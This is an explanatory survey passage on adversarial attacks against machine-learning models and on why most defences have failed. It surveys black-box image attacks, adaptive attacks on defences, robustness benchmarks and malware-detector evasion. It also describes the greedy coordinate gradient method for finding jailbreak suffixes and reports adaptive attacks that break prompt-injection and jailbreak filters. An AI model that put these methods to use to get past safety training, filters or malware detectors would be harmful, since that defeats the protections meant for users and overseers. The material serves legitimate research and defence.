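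The search can also work without gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it narrows the gap in score between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. In the L-infinity version, almost every pixel stays at the limit, ε above or below its original value. The squares shrink as the search goes on. If the first squares cover 5% of a picture 224 pixels wide, their sides are 50 pixels long, and the first reduction shortens them to 35.

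In untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. In some standard tests, it succeeded more often than white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that gradient masking can't affect it because it never uses a gradient.

### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the model's label has no slope to measure. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image on the wrong side of the border between classes. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies, and a targeted one starts from a real picture of the target class. The attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image unchanged, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still gives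 the wrong label. Lowd and Meek's spammer similarly started from an accepted message and brought it closer to his spam.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to reach its smallest change, which was comparable in size to those found by gradient attacks. On all three ImageNet networks, it found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings, although DeepFool, another gradient attack, found even smaller ones. In the targeted tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack.

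Far fewer queries can be enough if the change doesn't have to be minimal. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly looked like a cat, with no visible trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. These models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

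Ilyas and colleagues built a score from labels. They added random noise to an image many times and recorded how often the classifier still returned the target label, assuming that this happens more often the further the image is from the border. They could then estimate gradients as before, but each value of the score took many queries.

| What the model returns | Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|
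| Top label | Substitute for MNIST, any wrong class | 6,400 in total to train the substitute |
| All probabilities | Natural evolution strategies on ImageNet, chosen class | 11,550 per image (median) |
| Top label and its score | The same, starting from an image of the target class | 49,624 per image (median) |
| Top label | The same, with noise to replace the score | 2.7 million per image (median) |
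| Top label | Boundary Attack on ImageNet, any wrong class | 1.2 million per image (mean) |

The last two figures don't show which attack is more efficient, because one attack targets a chosen class within a fixed limit and the other minimises the change needed to produce any wrong class. The three rows for natural evolution strategies are easier to compare. In those rows, hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. In 2019, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 11,550 queries would take about six and a half minutes and 2.7 million would take 25 hours. A provider could also notice an account that sends a long series of nearly identical images.

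Later attacks get more information from each label. The Boundary Attack makes little use of failed steps, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to help estimate the gradient's direction. From a point on the border, it tries many small random steps, adds up those that give the wrong label, and subtracts those that don't. If steps to the right and upwards succeed while steps to the left and downwards fail, the sum points up and to the right, away from the border. The attack moves in that direction, then returns to the border by binary search along the line to the original image. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it as more effective than the Boundary Attack for the same number of queries.

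Binary search takes about ten queries to find the border to within a thousandth of the distance. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these queries when it compares two directions. It tests both at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. The attacker doesn't have to know exactly where either one crosses the border.

### Searching over words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Backpropagation gives a slope for each number, but the attacker can't follow the slopes in small steps, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't match any token. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* concludes that gradient attacks designed for images therefore don't apply directly to text.

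Greedy coordinate gradient, the method of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. The goal is to make a chatbot comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The score is the loss for a reply that opens by agreeing, on the assumption that a model that has begun to agree will usually continue. The attacker may change only a short string of tokens that he adds to the request. Each round has four steps:

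1. Use one pass of backpropagation to estimate how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss at each position.
2. Make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Choose a random sample of replacements from the shortlists and run the model on each to measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss.

The first step estimates the change in loss as g·(new embedding − old embedding), where g is the gradient for the token now in that position. The fast gradient sign method uses the same linear approximation, but it changes a pixel by perhaps 0.01, while a new token can change every number in the embedding by a large amount. The loss may therefore rise by 0.3 when the estimate was a fall of 1.2, and the third step is meant to catch such errors.

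The search space is also very large. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token and about 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Each round of the search changes one token, whereas PGD can alter every pixel of an image with one gradient. If each round tests 500 replacements and the search takes 500 rounds, the attacker has to run the model 250,000 times.

An attacker can add up the loss over several requests and several models to find one string that works for all of them, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles. The string might also transfer to a model whose parameters the attacker can't see.

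*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". A harmless or meaningless reply can therefore count as a success, and a harmful reply that contains the word "illegal" counts as a failure.

When a model accepts images as well as text, the attacker can again adjust continuous numbers. If he has the model's parameters, he can calculate the gradient of the loss for the reply he wants with respect to the pixels of an attached image, then use PGD to change them, without a shortlist of tokens. Salvatore and colleagues measured large regions of confident matches in CLIP in 2026, which suggests that he would have plenty of room to search but does not show how often such an attack would make a chatbot comply.

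| Attack | Goal | Permitted changes | Search | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | Chosen class | Any valid image, smallest L2 change | Gradient descent with Adam | Parameters |
| Projected gradient descent | Usually any wrong class | Every pixel within ε | Repeated gradient-sign steps | Parameters |
| Expectation over transformation | Chosen class from most views | Colours of an image or object, with a penalty on visible difference | Gradient averaged over random views | Parameters |
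| Audio attack | Exact chosen phrase | Quiet change to the recording | Adam, with a falling loudness limit | Parameters |
| Substitute model | Any wrong class | Every pixel within ε | Fast gradient sign method on a copy | Labels |
| ZOO | Chosen or any wrong class | Any valid image, smallest L2 change | Slopes measured a few pixels at a time | All probabilities |
| Natural evolution strategies | Chosen class | Every pixel within ε | Projected gradient descent with slopes from random patterns | Probabilities, top score or labels |
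| Square Attack | Chosen or any wrong class | L2 or L-infinity change within ε | Random squares | Scores for all classes |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen or any wrong class | Any valid image, smallest L2 change | Random walk along the border | Labels |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen or any wrong class | Any valid image, smallest L2 or L-infinity change | Gradient direction estimated at the border | Labels |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | Reply that opens by agreeing | A short string of added tokens | Shortlist from gradients, then direct tests | Parameters |

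## Why have most defences failed, and which have held up?

Most defences have failed because they stopped the attacks their designers tried without removing the adversarial examples. Other researchers then found the examples again using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Two methods have held up better. Adversarial training gives a network partial resistance that has survived years of stronger attacks, and randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input.

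### Three ways to hide a gradient

Defensive distillation accidentally masked gradients because its large logits made them round to zero. Many later defences had a similar weakness built into their design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three forms: shattered gradients, random gradients, and gradients that vanish or explode.

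A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or points the wrong way, often because the defence contains a step whose output jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, pixels of 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. The slope is therefore zero until the pixel passes 0.7 and the seventh digit changes to 1.

To get around this, the attacker runs the defended model as it is but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. The simplest case is a filter g that cleans an image before the classifier f sees it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker treats the slope of g as 1 and uses

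gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's loss rises at a rate of 3 as the rounded pixel gets brighter. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both round to 0.5, so the true slope is zero. The attacker uses a slope of 3 instead and keeps brightening the pixel. Once it passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6, and the loss jumps by about 0.3. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced g with the approximation when computing the model's output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was targeting a different model.

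Random gradients come from defences that make a random choice each time they classify an image. One defence resized the image to a random size and added a random border. A gradient calculated for one size and border may not help with the next. Its designers called an attack on all the possible choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, this time averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices instead of camera angles. They got the classifier to choose their target class for every image, even when they counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten tries.

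Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of calculations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby, then classifies the result. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps in the chain. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is almost 14,000. The attacker can again treat the whole chain as if it left the image unchanged, or search only among images that it does leave unchanged, which removes the need for its gradient.

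Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on one of these three effects, and the new attacks broke six of those completely. The attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend, succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their results held.

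The table shows four of the results, all for an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

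Several warning signs can reveal a masked gradient without a new attack. A one-step attack shouldn't beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A larger perturbation limit should make the attack more successful, and with no limit it should always succeed, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

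### Why were the designers' own tests too weak?

In 2017 almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. They attacked each one under the threat model its designers had set. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the designers had claimed, and found that most added no robustness. They needed no new techniques, so they blamed the mistaken claims on how the designers had run their tests.

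Researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others stopped their attacks too early. K-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, was tested with some attacks that ran for only 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point. Repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Its designers had also deliberately made the gradient useless, and they assumed that no black-box attack could be stronger than one that transfers examples from a separately trained copy.

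Tramèr and colleagues found that this network's loss consisted of tiny plateaus with sudden jumps between them. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This attack cut the accuracy of a network that combined the defence with adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

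Other defences were tested with attacks that optimised for the wrong goal. One detector added random noise to each image and flagged the image if the logits changed in an unusual way. Projected gradient descent produces images on which the network is abnormally confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the network's classification. The detector could recognise both, and its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none when they also averaged over the noise.

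Complicated defences can hide simple faults. One classifier combined three networks, four separate scores and a random element. Its scores varied so much that it misclassified unaltered images in 5% to 10% of attempts. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64%.

Combining several weak defences doesn't help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested a combination of several detectors and found it not significantly more resistant to attack than the detectors on their own. One adversarial example often fooled several of the defences at once.

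Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### The same mistake with language models

Developers of defences for language models have often gone back to static tests, which reuse a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injections, and others jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

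Two defences that add instructions to the prompt stopped all but about 1% of the static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Another defence relied on a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker. It failed in 76% of attempts even when the attack program had no information about the check, and in 95% when it did.

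Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. Together, the participants succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On a selected set of cases, they succeeded 100% of the time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares many people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would do better than the program, but it does show that an automated test can miss attacks that people find. With images, however, a simple gradient search breaks most defences far more reliably than a person could by hand.

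The attackers in this study could use a lot of computing power, and some had access to a filter's confidence scores. The results show that the defences can be broken, but give little indication of how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

For three of the twelve defences, the developers trained the model on attacks they had prepared in advance. Earlier work on images had shown that this gives little protection against new attacks. Training works better if the program keeps searching for new attacks on the current version of the model.

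### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues developed in 2017, solves a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where no entry of δ exceeds ε.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label of the image x, and L is the loss. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the network to make this worst loss as small as possible. In practice, training repeats three steps:

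1. Take a batch of training images and use projected gradient descent to find a harmful change to each, within the limit ε.
2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
3. Attack the next batch using the new weights.

The inner search is only approximate, which is why the strength of the attack used in training matters so much.

The method tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because it discourages the network from using features that are useful but fragile. In the earlier made-up example, feature A averages +1 or −1, while feature B, which is more accurate but fragile, averages only +0.05 or −0.05. A linear classifier that makes the best use of both is right 99.6% of the time, but its accuracy falls to about 2% if an attacker can shift each feature by 0.1.

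For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which is to move each feature by 0.1 in the direction that most increases the loss. Using feature B then does more harm than good, because the attacker can shift it by twice its average value. The best solution to the min-max problem therefore uses only A. This classifier is right 82% of the time under attack, but only 84% of the time without one.

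Training also takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. They trained their best network on hundreds of millions of computer-generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, although it only classifies the small images in CIFAR-10.

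The protection also depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained only on small L-infinity changes has limited resistance to changes measured by another distance metric.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Defences are hard to compare when each team tests its own with a different attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs a fixed set of four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent with different objectives, one searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the test researchers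 widely consider the most reliable.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank networks. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
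| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |

Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack on their own network left it with 45.8% accuracy, and years of better attacks lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. Few other defences of that period kept any of their claimed robustness.

The network in the last row was still the most robust when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. Even this network misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack. It gets 6.4% wrong without an attack, and the attack adds another 18.4%.

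*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the record by modifying the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It removes small variations in each internal signal around its average. For example, if a signal averages 0.40 and the threshold is 0.05, every value from 0.35 to 0.45 becomes 0.40. An attacker can then no longer exploit changes within this range, while the network loses very little useful information.

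This flat range also has a slope of zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They report that the modified networks also resisted black-box attacks better, and that an adaptive attack reduced the gain only slightly. Even so, the last 1.6 percentage points of the record are less certain than the 73.71% from adversarial training alone. The method doesn't help a network with only ordinary training.

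A fixed set of attacks can overestimate robustness if it doesn't suit the defence. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%. RobustBench therefore accepts results from stronger adaptive attacks and excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop to classify an image. These properties roughly match the three causes of hidden gradients described above.

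Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinarily trained networks. Where he could find results for the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 4.0 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, and 7.9 points with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures with 100 classes.

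The most robust CIFAR-10 network looks better by this measure, but it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier, which has a different design and reaches 99.5% accuracy. Someone who rarely faces attacks may not think the added robustness is worth the extra mistakes.

### Randomised smoothing

A defence that does well against AutoAttack may still fail against a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no attack can succeed by changing the input up to a certain size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee in 2019.

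The method starts with an ordinary classifier, preferably one that has trained on noisy images. To classify an image, the program makes many copies, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The final answer is the class that comes up most often. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the most common class has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no change to the image with an L2 size below

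R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.326 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Of all the classifiers that label 99% of the original cloud "cat", the easiest to fool has a flat border at right angles to the attacker's change. For 99% of the cloud to lie on the "cat" side, this border must be 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the cloud's centre. If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, any classifier that started at 99% therefore still labels at least 63% of the noisy copies "cat",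 whatever the shape of its borders. The share cannot fall to one half until the image has moved by 1.16.

Randomness plays a different role here than in random resizing, where it made the gradient hard to calculate. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker searches, so it also covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the noise distribution completely.

The program estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose all the copies give the same class and the user accepts an error risk of 0.1%. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on p is 0.9931, which gives R = 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and R is 1.91, so a hundred times the computation increases the guaranteed distance by just over half.

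More noise (a larger σ) gives a larger radius R for the same p, but it lowers p by making the images harder to recognise. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80, R falls from 1.16 to 0.84. Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet classifier that was correct and certified for 49% of test images at an L2 distance of 0.5.

The guarantee is that the answer won't change, even if it is wrong, so a smoothed classifier can be certified when it labels a dog as a cat. The guarantee also covers only changes measured by L2 distance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel value by one step on the 256-level brightness scale gives an L2 distance of 1.52, which exceeds R = 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same R protects against changes of about five steps to every value, while the leaderboard allows eight. Rotating a picture, rewording a sentence or adding code to a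 program can easily exceed any such limit without changing what the input is.

### Do larger models or more computation help?

More computation has made image classifiers more robust, but progress is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With good computer-generated images, they found it best to increase network size and the amount of data at about the same rate. A network with 79 million parameters kept 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same amount of training computation scored about one percentage point lower because it was trained on too little data for its size.

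Their formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or by their estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors then available. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained, and a better architecture or training method could change it.

They also suggest that part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. The L-infinity bound of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the true class in such small pictures, particularly when the attack targets a robust network.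 Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy under attack would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%, though three people are a very small sample.

Size alone has not protected language models either. In 2025, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but more computation. Nasr and colleagues tested a filter protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's largest models, and their adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

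The evidence is more encouraging for computation at inference, when the model is answering a request. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study of the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The models became more robust to a variety of attacks when they reasoned more, although they had not been adversarially trained for these tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions.

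Tong Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in smaller open models later that year, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* But when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

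## What changes when the target is a malware or phishing detector?

An attacker who targets a malware or phishing detector has to produce a program that still runs or a web page that still collects passwords. This makes gradient attacks harder to use than on images, but most program files have places where an attacker can add data without affecting how the program runs.

### From a file to a verdict

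Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns analysts have extracted from known malware. A learned detector instead uses a trained model, which may also recognise malware that nobody has analysed yet. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) lists Windows Defender, Avast and Cylance among the products that use machine learning.

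Some detectors use features that engineers chose. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes a model that computes 2,381 features from a Windows program without running it. These features include the functions the program imports, the properties of its header and how random its bytes look.

Other detectors read the bytes directly. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to two million bytes. It converts each byte into eight numbers and divides the file into windows of 500 bytes. Each of its 128 filters measures how well each window matches a pattern, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. The final layers turn these 128 values into a probability that the file is malware. More recent byte-level detectors use transformers, the type of network behind language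 models, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

Phishing detectors may examine a page's address, its code or its appearance. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial system that compares each page with the websites of well-known brands. A page that matches a brand's real site exactly counts as legitimate. Otherwise, the system calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates a brand, and classifies high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless. Pages in between go to human analysts, but users can still see them.

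Developers normally decide what share of harmless files a detector may block by mistake. They then score a large collection of harmless files and set the blocking threshold so that only that share scores above it. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless files and 4 for malicious ones.

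| Permitted false-alarm rate | Threshold | False alarms | Malicious files caught | Reduction needed for an average malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 999 | 95 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 100 | 82 | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 10 | 61 | 0.28 |

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more malware even without an attack, and an attacker has to lower a file's score by less to evade it. An attack success rate therefore applies only to the threshold at which the researchers measured it. Draganovic and colleagues report that companies tune phishing detectors to minimise false alarms, and that one security company counted over 9,000 evasions in one month.

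### Why might a gradient step produce no working program?

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model uses, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs. A function φ converts an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attack in feature space looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ, for example by minimising the gap between class scores that Carlini and Wagner used. The attacker then needs a working program z′ for which

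φ(z′) = x + δ.

An attacker can easily turn altered features back into an image because the features are the pixels. For software, the function φ that maps a program to its features usually has no inverse, so the attacker can't calculate the modified program z′ from the altered features. φ usually has no gradient either, so backpropagation can't continue from the features to the program.

Suppose a detector uses the number of imported functions, the file size and the average randomness of the bytes. Following the gradient might mean importing 2.4 fewer functions and making the bytes less random without changing the file size. But a program cannot import a fraction of a function, and it could crash if a function it calls is removed. Adding repetitive data would make the bytes less random, but would also enlarge the file.

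Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a problem-space attack:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. He may be able to add code, for example, but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do its harm. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define equivalence as passing the same set of tests.
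- **Plausibility.** The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Plausibility is especially important in phishing, because the page has to deceive its victim as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, reports two user studies with 470 participants, in which most adversarial phishing pages deceived people about as well as unaltered ones.

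Even a permitted change can have unwanted effects on the features. If an attacker adds a function call, he may also have to add the data it needs and the library it comes from. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η, so that the real program has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a linear detector blocks any app with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.5. The attacker finds a feature that lowers the score by 2, which should bring it to −0.5. But if the code for this feature also needs a permission that adds 0.7 and a library that adds 0.1, the app scores 0.3 and the detector still blocks it. In another app, such side effects might lower the score instead. The attacker can rarely calculate them in advance, so he has to build the program and test it, or aim for a score well below 0.

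Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that satisfies the constraints real objects place on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount without side effects, which is possible with pixels but generally not with programs.

Researchers attacked DREBIN, a linear Android malware detector that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They assumed full knowledge of the detector and added working code from harmless apps to malicious ones, without removing anything. In experiments with 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that forces the attacker to change more features. Creating each altered app took a few minutes on average. An earlier attack had only added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions, and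 a cleaning step could remove any entries the app never used.

### Attacks on MalConv

A detector that reads raw bytes is easier to attack because the attacker can choose the value of any byte that doesn't affect how the program runs. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) trained MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless programs. To evade it, they added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious programs, which was at most 1% of the million bytes their version of the network could read.

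Bytes are discrete, like a language model's tokens, so a small gradient step rarely lands on a valid one. The attack therefore picks a valid byte close to the gradient's direction. It evaded the network in 60% of cases, while random bytes had little effect.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, tested whether such attacks also work on a network trained with far more data. They compared three MalConv networks, each on 400 malicious programs that it had detected. The table shows how many of these programs evaded detection after the researchers added 10,000 bytes to each.

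| Training set | Random bytes | Bytes copied from harmless programs | Bytes chosen with one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 programs | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| EMBER, a public set of 900,000 programs | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million programs | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was more accurate than the one with the least (89% compared with 73%), but a single gradient step evaded it far more often. The 1% in the first row doesn't show that the network with the least training data was robust, because Kolosnjaji and colleagues used a similar amount of data and their attack, which could take up to 20 rounds, succeeded 60% of the time.

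Suciu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to MalConv's design. The 10,000 added bytes fill only 20 windows, compared with about 4,195 in the largest file the network accepts. But the network keeps only each filter's strongest response and ignores where in the file it occurred, so a few added windows can outweigh much of the original program if they produce stronger responses.

An attacker can also change existing bytes. Every Windows program begins with a header left over from the DOS operating system, and much of it has no effect on how the program runs. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) changed only this header in 60 malicious programs, and 52 of them evaded MalConv. The network had learned to rely on bytes that have little to do with what a program does, much as image classifiers rely on useful but fragile features.

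### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had bypassed CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on a learned model. They analysed the software and found that the model was strongly biased towards classifying files as safe if they resembled one video game. They added text from the game to malicious files without changing the malicious code. The product then classified as safe all ten of the leading malicious programs they tried, and nearly 90% of a sample of 384.

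BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance earlier that year, disputed that this was a universal bypass and said the technique could defeat one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It reported that it had corrected the scoring on its servers and would update customers' installed software within days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering.

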